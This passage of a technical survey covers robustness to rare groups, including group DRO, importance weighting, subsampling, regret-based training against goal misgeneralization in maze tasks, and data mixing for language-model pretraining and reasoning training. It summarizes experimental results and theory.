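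Small samples also make failures hard to detect. A model with a 20 percent error rate has an 11 percent chance of making no mistakes on ten test examples.

### Missing an environment altogether

When researchers sample whole environments, a rare type of environment may supply no data. If each draw has probability $p$ of selecting that type, the chance that $k$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$, this chance is about 37 percent after 100 draws and falls below 5 percent after about 300.

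Environment types that are each rare can together make up a large share of all environments. If there are 100 equally likely types of hospital, a training sample of 100 hospitals misses about 37 types on average. The next hospital has about a 37 percent chance of belonging to a type that was not in the training sample.

### Why extra weight can stop working

Multiplying the loss on rare examples by a large weight can fail to help when the network is large enough to fit every training example. Once the loss on each example is close to zero, the weighted sum is close to zero for any choice of weights, so minimizing it no longer selects one such network over another. Group DRO has the same difficulty, because a network with no training loss on average also has none in its worst group.

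The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, shows how the effect fades. Let the margin $m$ be the model's score for the correct label, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. For large margins the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)} .$$

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 5 but makes almost no difference when they are around 500, and margins keep growing as the model trains on data it can separate perfectly. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the exact version of this result for linear models. Logistic regression on separable data converges to the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is largest relative to the norm of its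 parameters, whether or not the examples are weighted.

A weight's influence fades as margins grow because the loss has an exponential tail. If the loss instead fell like $m^{-\alpha}$, where $m$ is the margin, a weight of $w$ would be equivalent to dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and its influence would not fade.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested importance weights on several architectures and datasets. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough training, the results for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1 were indistinguishable from those without weights. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021)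 later gave a theoretical account based on margins and gradient descent. A small replication on photographs, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded with training.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues illustrate how few training examples a rare group can have. To make Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95 percent of each type onto its usual background, which left only 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a dataset of real celebrity photographs, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 training images.

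They fine-tuned the same pretrained network with standard settings until it fitted the training data, and again with an L2 penalty at least 1,000 times stronger. Each cell shows average, then worst-group, test accuracy.

| Task and penalty | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
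| CelebA, strong | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, ERM classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images correctly in every group. It failed on the rare groups only when tested on new images. Group DRO did no better on CelebA, as expected from the argument about zero loss, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds even though both networks fitted all the training images. The group weights must have influenced which solution training reached, so the theory for linear models doesn't fully describe these networks.

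The strong penalty prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Under ERM, the network lost accuracy in the rare groups, where even training accuracy fell to 36 percent on Waterbirds and 40 percent on CelebA. Group DRO kept training accuracy above 93 percent in every group, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Regularization alone therefore lowered accuracy in the worst group, and helped only when combined with an objective that protects rare groups.

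Even then, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. A larger constant overcompensated and reduced performance on the bigger groups.

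The Waterbirds results depend on a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues could build this set because they could create new images, which isn't possible in most applications. They expect tuning for the worst group to be noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

### Memorizing as few examples as possible

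Many possible networks fit all the training data, and some of them rely on the bird instead of the background. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) suggest that training tends to find a solution that memorizes few examples. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 images have the usual background and 50 don't, and that a simple rule based on the bird's shape is right for 80 percent of images in both groups. A network that relies on the background has to memorize only the 50 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorize 200 images. Reweighting the examples doesn't change these counts, so training still tends to produce a network that relies on the background.

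Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with one reliable but noisy input, one spurious input and many random inputs that it can use to memorize examples. Among the solutions that fit every example with a set margin, max-margin training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That sum grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier relies on the spurious input, but with the total number of examples if it relies on the reliable one. When at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority and the spurious input is precise enough, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples in its worst group. A model without the random inputs can keep that error below one quarter.

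Larger models also did worse on rare groups in these experiments. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent with reweighting, while networks wide enough to fit all the data had errors above 60 percent. Average error, however, fell as the networks grew. In simulations, increasing model size did not hurt the worst group when the groups were equally large or when the spurious input carried no information.

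One remedy that follows from this explanation is to discard majority examples instead of giving minority ones more weight. If the thousand images are cut to 50 with the usual background and 50 without, a network that relies on the background must still memorize 50 images, but one that relies on shape must memorize only 20. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had errors of 25.6 and 11.3 percent.

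*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting groups to the same size can also help by removing a large group's extra influence on a max-margin boundary. The most extreme examples determine this boundary, and when the data have heavy tails, a large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups matched more elaborate state-of-the-art methods. They also found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models and less during training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with the first finding in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Resampling came within two points of group DRO's worst-group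 accuracy on all four image datasets, including 87.4 against 89.0 percent on CelebA.

Small differences between papers mean little, however. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 41.1 percent in one set of experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, 47.8 percent in another, and 62.6 percent in the comparison by Park and colleagues. Choices about when to stop training and how to tune can therefore matter more than the few points that separate the better methods.

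### Whether ERM has already learned the right features

Subsampling discards most of the data on the assumption that the whole network needs retraining, but it may not. A common objection to blaming ERM is that it often learns the features rare groups need and only gives them the wrong weights in the network's last layer.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) is the main source of this view. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps all of a trained network except the last layer, which it refits on data with equal numbers from each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 62.6 percent for ERM and 90.2 percent for DFR, with average accuracy almost unchanged at 97 percent. Because DFR changes only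 the last layer, the 28-point gain is strong evidence that the network had already learned to recognize the birds.

This is consistent with how estimation error scales with $d/(np)$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients to learn from the rare examples. Refitting only the last layer makes $d$ much smaller, while the rest of the network is still trained on all $n$ examples.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a network's accuracy before its last layer is refitted can be a poor guide to the quality of its features. Two versions of the paper's Waterbirds network had worst-group accuracies of 69 and 79 percent, but both reached about 90 percent after refitting. These networks were trained with an additional penalty for differences between inferred environments, so the result doesn't establish what plain ERM learns.

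On other datasets, retraining the last layer recovers less. Jo and colleagues report that DFR raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.7 to 80.7 percent, but group DRO reaches 89.3 percent. On a set of coloured digits, DFR reaches 59.8 percent and group DRO 73.1 percent. Either the original features were incomplete or there was too little balanced data to find the right weights for them.

Calling ERM's weights wrong also assumes a goal other than average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so using the feature can improve predictions when the test data resemble the training data. On CelebA, DFR raises worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy from 94.9 to 90.6 percent.

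### When the rare group itself changes

Group DRO, balancing and last-layer retraining all rely on the few rare examples being representative of their group. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the rare group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 percent on the original data to 59.8 percent, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 92.4 percent. The worst-group accuracy of DFR, a last-layer retraining method, was 50.3 percent.

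The paper's own method reached 72.1 percent. During training, it shifts each example's internal representation in the direction that most increases the loss, by a distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. Examples from small groups can therefore move further, which allows for greater uncertainty about what those groups look like.

The same test on Waterbirds had a different result. The training set's waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as ducks, and the test set's were all seabirds, yet group DRO scored 91.7 percent, slightly above its 90.6 percent on the original data. Jo and colleagues attribute this to three landbird species that were mislabeled in the original dataset. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1 percent without the shift, so the shift lowered its score by about two points.

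These shifts are deliberate, and chance alone would rarely produce anything so extreme. If 5 percent of a group wear glasses, a random sample of 56 people includes none of them about 6 percent of the time, but a sample of 1,387 almost always includes some. The CelebA result is therefore better evidence about changing conditions than about unlucky sampling.

### Income prediction

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps between ERM and group DRO. The researchers trained small networks on census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. They divided the 47,621 people into six groups by three racial categories and two income labels. The two smallest groups, high earners who are Black and high earners of another non-white race, each make up about 1 percent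 of the total. The training data contained equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions.

| Measure | ERM | Group DRO | Konti and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted mean accuracy over groups | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The figure of 0.08 is easy to misread because the groups are defined partly by the income label. A model that always predicts a low income is right about everyone in the three low-income groups and wrong about everyone in the three high-income groups. Its mean accuracy over groups is 0.50 and its worst-group accuracy is zero, but it is right about 76 percent of the people in the dataset. ERM's results are close to this, so much of its failure probably comes from the small number of high earners overall rather than the rarity of particular racial groups. Balancing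 the two income labels alone might close much of the gap, but Konti and colleagues did not include that comparison.

Their method also allows for uncertainty within each group. When they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 90 percent to 10 percent, the method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 0.60 and 0.63, while group DRO's was around 0.40 to 0.45 and ERM's remained below 0.1.

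### Choosing which data to collect

When a rare environment has too little data, the direct remedy is to collect more from it. Suppose a budget allows $N$ examples, each environment has its own coefficients, and an environment with $n_e$ examples has excess risk $c/n_e$. The following table shows the excess risks, as multiples of $c/N$, for a rare environment with 1 percent of the weight in use.

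| Share of data from the rare environment | Excess risk, common | Excess risk, rare | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 9.1% | 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Making $n_e$ proportional to $\sqrt{w(e)}$ minimizes the average and gives the rare environment 9.1 percent of the data. Even someone who cares only about the average should therefore collect rare examples at about nine times their share in use. Collecting equal amounts from each environment minimizes the worst case, and here the resulting average is no higher than under proportional sampling.

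When environments share features, equal amounts of data from each may be unnecessary for another reason. If 80 percent of both waterbirds and landbirds appear on land, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, even though two groups are four times as large as the others. Using the background would not make a network with unlimited data more accurate.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such mixes in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, using a model with normally distributed features. Equal groups give a mean accuracy across groups of 92.1 percent, and a tenth of the mixes they tried score above 91.8 percent. They then calculate which change in the mix would raise this mean fastest. In tests on three image datasets and one dataset of online comments, changing the mix in this way improved accuracy faster than moving towards equal groups. However,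 they chose starting mixes for which their theory predicted a substantial difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The theory also assumes the best possible classifier for each mix, so it leaves out the estimation error of small groups.

Copying rare examples is a poor substitute for new ones. On an unbalanced version of Waterbirds with 9,000 images, Pan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 37.6 percent without resampling and 36.6 percent after oversampling rare groups until all groups were the same size. Removing common examples to reach the mix they had calculated raised it to 84.8 percent. They also report 83.7 percent for removing examples until the groups were the same size, with a mean across groups of 77.7 percent. At least one of those two figures must be wrong, because a mean cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

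## Rare situations in reinforcement learning and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward. Developers often train in simulators, where they can produce as many examples of a rare situation as they like, but knowing which rare situations matter is difficult.

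Domain randomization, the standard approach, draws simulated situations from a fixed distribution and maximizes average reward, much as pooled ERM minimizes average loss. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show how this can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A policy that always runs to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as one that looks for the cheese.

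### Levels and goals

A level $\theta$ is an environment defined by one setting of the simulator's free parameters, such as the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. A goal is a reward function. The return $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with later rewards counting for less. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in that level and the policy's return.

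The true goal rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. A proxy goal, which nobody uses in training, would reward it for reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they can tell the two goals apart:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training there can never discourage a policy from pursuing the proxy goal.
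- A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can usually run to the corner and stay there without touching the cheese, which makes the level distinguishing. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment distribution. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

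### A near-optimal policy with the wrong goal

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and its true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that falls more than $C$ short. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average shortfall in training is at most

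$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon .$$

In deployment, the policy loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, it loses at most 0.001 of the average return in training and more than 0.8 in deployment.

This failure occurs because training stops short of the optimum, not because the environments conflict. The policy observes the level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. By the earlier bound for inexact minimization, the mean regret over the distinguishing levels in training is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so the bound tightens gradually as these levels become more common.

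The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen. A policy that looks for the cheese is also within the tolerance, as is one that stands still whenever the cheese is outside the corner. Which policy training finds depends on details of the network and learning algorithm that the theorem doesn't model. Only experiments can show whether training produces the intended policy, one with the wrong goal, or one that fails in some less purposeful way.

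### What minimax regret guarantees

The alternative is to choose the policy whose largest regret over all levels is lowest. Because the policy observes the level, some policy has zero regret in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any deployment distribution (Theorem 2). The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing.

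In practice, an adversary has to search for the levels with the highest regret. If the levels it finds always have regret within $\eta$ of the maximum, the guarantee weakens only to $\varepsilon + \eta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

The two theorems use the same symbol for tolerances that are not equally hard to reach. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 on levels with a share of 1 in 100,000, training on the average would have to come within 0.0000001 of the optimum. With minimax regret, the tolerance can be 0.01 itself, but it must be met in every level, and the theorem does not provide a method for doing that.

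It also assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, for example with a simulator or a learned world model, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If they are, the agent would learn the error more thoroughly because the adversary concentrates training on those levels.

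Regret matters here for the same reason as in supervised learning. Some mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy has a return of zero in them. If training maximized the lowest return across mazes, a policy that finds the cheese whenever possible would score no better than any other. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze because no policy can do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret doesn't select it.

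The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot observe the level. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the tolerance grows by the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the lowest regret achievable on the deployment distribution. In the regression with coefficients of 1 and −4, for example, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 6.25, but zero regret is achievable if only common environments occur in deployment. The guarantee then allows a shortfall of 6.25, which is the minimax predictor's actual shortfall.

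### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three maze tasks. For each task, they wrote one generator that produces almost all non-distinguishing levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing levels. They varied the second generator's share of training from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. The main tests used only levels from the second generator, so the scores measure performance in the rare situations rather than on average.

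| Task | Common levels | Rare levels | Share of rare levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce. But when chests are scarce, a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it will never use.

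Below these thresholds, domain randomization still did well on the common levels and earned a high proxy return on the rare ones. The mouse had learned to navigate but was heading for the wrong place, which does not follow from the theorem alone. The thresholds are surprisingly high. At a share of 1 percent, a mouse that never reaches the cheese in the rare levels loses at most 0.01 of the average return, which was evidently too little for training to correct. The thresholds also depend on the task. In earlier work by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a platform game, a share of 2 percent was enough. Much longer training made domain randomization only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish.

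The regret-based methods belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary keeps changing the training levels to raise the policy's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two:

- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of levels. It alternates between sampling new levels from the original distribution, estimating the policy's regret on them, and training on levels from the buffer. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay.
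- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a common level into a rare one.

Each method needs an estimate of regret. A practical estimator takes the highest return the policy has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return there. For comparison, an oracle computed the best possible return by solving each maze exactly.

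In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when rare levels made up 1 percent of the original distribution, where domain randomization failed, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The adversaries achieved this by selecting rare levels far more often than they occurred in the original distribution. Level replay with the practical estimator was the least robust regret-based method overall, partly because it can replay a rare level only after sampling one.

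Failures also varied in degree. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained policy from each setting, fixed the walls and the starting point, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Policies trained with better methods or larger shares found the cheese in more positions.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the rare levels, so the mouse seldom achieves a high return by chance, and the estimator underestimates the highest possible return. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, but the mouse has never done better than 1. If its current average is also 1, the estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is 2. The estimates therefore did not lead the adversary to favour these levels, and ACCEL's editing seems to have made the problem worse by filling the buffer with more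 levels of the wrong kind.

These results are good evidence that rare situations can determine which goal a policy learns, and that concentrating training on high-regret situations can correct that goal. However, the strongest results depend on an oracle that uses an exact solution, which is available for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

### Choosing the text for a language model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The text comes from domains such as web pages, books and computer code, and their shares of the collection form the mixing distribution. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average loss over a domain is the log-perplexity, and lower is better.

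Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose the shares. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains. At each step, compare the proxy's loss with the reference model's on every token, count negative differences as zero, and raise the weight of domains where the average difference is large.
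3. Average the domain weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The second step aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i \big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is now the weight of domain $i$ and $L_i$ is its average loss. Xie and colleagues call the bracket excess loss. It works as an estimate of regret, so text that is hard for any model to predict does not attract all the weight. When they used the proxy's loss alone, or only the reference model's, the final model was less accurate.

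The estimate depends on the quality of the reference model. If the default mix contains too little of a domain for the reference model to learn it well, the proxy can match that poor result, and the domain appears to need no extra weight. One remedy is to repeat the procedure, using each round's weights to train the next reference model. On a second collection with eight domains, the first round's weights gave about the same accuracy on test tasks as equal weights. The second round's weights matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on those tasks.

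The main test used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. Small models determined how much weight each domain received in training a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Weights for the 8-billion-parameter model | Worst domain, log-perplexity | Mean over domains | Domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| DoReMi, 70-million-parameter proxy | 1.63 | 1.53 | 22 of 22 |
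| DoReMi, 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 | 22 of 22 |
| DoReMi, 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| DoReMi, 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22 of 22 |

This evaluation measures performance in each domain, including the smallest. With the 280-million-parameter proxy, log-perplexity fell by 0.25 in the worst domain and by 0.24 on average, so the gain was general and did not come from making well-served domains worse. Mean accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points.

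The largest increase in the new weights went to Pile-CC, a varied set of web pages, which rose from 11 to 61 percent. Some small domains also gained, with YouTube subtitles rising from 0.4 to 5.0 percent and philosophy papers from 0.3 to 2.7 percent. Scientific preprints dropped from 10.5 to 0.4 percent, yet the model predicted them better than before. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, while the domains in between teach skills that carry over to the rest. If so, the default mix wasted training time, and the trade-off between domains came more from limited training time than from a need for different predictors.

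Group DRO worked better for choosing training data than for training the model directly. The 1-billion-parameter proxy, trained with Group DRO, did worse than an ordinary model of the same size in all 22 domains, and its worst-domain log-perplexity was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. A new model of that size, trained on text sampled with the proxy's weights, did better than the ordinary model in 19 of the 22 domains, but its worst-domain log-perplexity was only slightly lower, at 1.92.

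### Disputes over cost and stability

Setting DoReMi's weights took 8 percent as much computation as training the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, instead writes that DoReMi takes three times as much computation in total as ordinary training, which would be right only if the two auxiliary models were as large as the final one. Xie and colleagues trained on about 105 billion tokens (200,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens), but Zhang writes that DoReMi's only demonstration used 30 billion.

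Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, report that DoReMi's search used over 87 times as much computation as their own method. But by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, DoReMi's search used only about 0.2 percent as much computation as training their final 1-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, so the computation it requires is a weaker objection than it first appears.

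The instability of DoReMi's weights is a more serious concern. Yuan and colleagues show that the weights oscillate throughout training, which they attribute to noisy losses on text that the model sees only once. The weights also changed with the size of the proxy. *RegMix* (2024) points out that Pile-CC received a weight of 0.67 with a 280-million-parameter proxy and less than 0.20 with a 1-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues also noticed this and suggested that several quite different sets of weights may be locally optimal. Their results partly support this, because both proxies led to improvements in every domain. But the worst-domain figures of 1.46 and 1.58 differ enough that the choice of proxy still matters.

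Yuan and colleagues judge the methods by mean accuracy over 13 general tests. Hand-chosen weights scored 45.8 percent, DoReMi 47.9 percent and their own method 48.5 percent. A model trained only on Pile-CC scored 47.8 percent, almost as much as DoReMi, so a model can do well on this average without seeing any other domain. The average therefore provides almost no information about how well the methods work on rare domains.

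### Changing the loss instead of the mix

A domain's share of the training text determines both how many examples the model sees from it and how strongly errors in that domain affect the model's parameters. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects by keeping the mix of domains fixed and multiplying each domain's loss by a weight.

They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. The unweighted model scored 31.4 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 27.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss raised the scores to 32.3 and 38.6 percent. It also improved both scores when the mix was three to one, so a simple trade-off between the domains cannot explain the gains.

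Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason, using linear regression on two domains that share no input directions. Remixing can raise one domain's influence only by taking examples from the other, which makes the other's gradient estimates noisier. Loss weights change a domain's influence without changing the mix of examples. They prove that if each domain gets its own best learning rate, no other mix with a shared learning rate can match or beat the results in both domains. Another mix may still do better in one domain, so the result does not show that reweighting beats every other mix.

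Searching for the best fixed weight would require many training runs, so their method, LARE, sets the weights during training. After an initial period, each domain's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{recent average loss}}},$$

scaled so that the average weight is 1. The square root comes from a simple classification model with noisy labels, in which the size of the gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss.

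This is nearly the opposite of a worst-case rule, because it gives more weight to the domain with the lower loss. In the two-domain experiment, mathematics ended with 2.41 times the weight of general knowledge, which implies that its loss was about a sixth as large. Group DRO on the raw losses would have shifted weight towards general knowledge.

In the largest experiment, with 240 billion tokens, mathematics and code each supplied 6.25 percent of the data.

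| Test | Domain | Unweighted | LARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 29.7% | 46.8% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 15.8% | 24.8% |
| HumanEval | Code | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| MBPP | Code | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Each test belongs to one domain, so the table shows performance in the two rare domains, where nearly all the gain occurs. Most of the figures come from single runs, so the gain of less than one point on MMLU is uncertain, but variation between runs could hardly explain the 17-point gain on GSM8K.

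Other evidence favours changing the mix. For a given set of domain weights, Yuan and colleagues found that sampling text in those proportions gave a clearly lower validation loss than sampling uniformly and reweighting the losses. Xie and colleagues suspect that loss reweighting is also why their large proxy performed so badly. The size of the weights may explain the disagreement. Pile-CC supplies one in 22 examples, so giving it 61 percent of the influence means weighting its loss at about 13 times the average, and a few examples then dominate each update. LARE's weights differed by a factor of about two. Modest loss weights on top of a sensible mix may therefore work where large ones fail, but none of these papers tests that directly.

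In the earlier image experiments, loss weights stopped having an effect once the networks fitted every training example. A language model trained on most of its text only once stays far from zero loss, so loss weights can continue to affect it throughout training.

### Learning to reason

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the problem's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

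If the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, it gets at least one right answer in four attempts only 19 percent of the time. Very hard problems can therefore make up much of the training set but contribute little to learning.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to groups defined by difficulty. They track how often the model solves each problem in eight attempts and sort the problems into bins by success rate. Problems change bins as the model improves, so nobody has to label the groups in advance. They then test two methods separately:

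- Prompt-GDRO keeps a smoothed average loss for each bin and multiplies the advantages by a weight that grows exponentially with it. Using the average rather than the total prevents large bins from dominating.
- Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers per problem, keeping the mean at four. In theory, the number that minimizes the noise in the updates is proportional to the square root of a bin's variance.

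The table covers three sizes of the Qwen3 model trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. It gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was right.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, or 9 to 13 percent in relative terms. They are averages over benchmarks, taken at each run's best checkpoint, and do not measure improvement on the groups where the model had performed worst. Gains on individual benchmarks vary by benchmark and model. For the smallest model, Prompt-GDRO added 12.6 points on MATH 500 but only 1.5 on the much harder AIME competition problems. For the mid-sized model, it added 3.7 points on MATH 500 and 10.5 on a set of olympiad problems.

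Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small side study on the MATH dataset. It was 33.9 percent with GRPO, 37.7 percent with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 percent with Prompt-GDRO. This is direct evidence of a benefit to the worst group, but the researchers call the study a toy.

Prompt-GDRO may also not target the hardest problems. Its loss comes from the advantages, which average to zero for every problem by construction. Until an update changes the policy that wrote the answers, a problem's loss is therefore only a small penalty for departing from the original model, however many of the answers are wrong. Consistent with this, the measured weights early in training lean towards bins with higher success rates than the typical problem. Panaganti and colleagues describe these bins as the frontier of what the model can learn. Focusing on them is a different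 aim from protecting the worst group, though it may well be the best use of training time.

The extra bookkeeping also takes time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes advantages took 0.04 seconds per step with GRPO, 0.36 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO.

### When noise looks like the worst case

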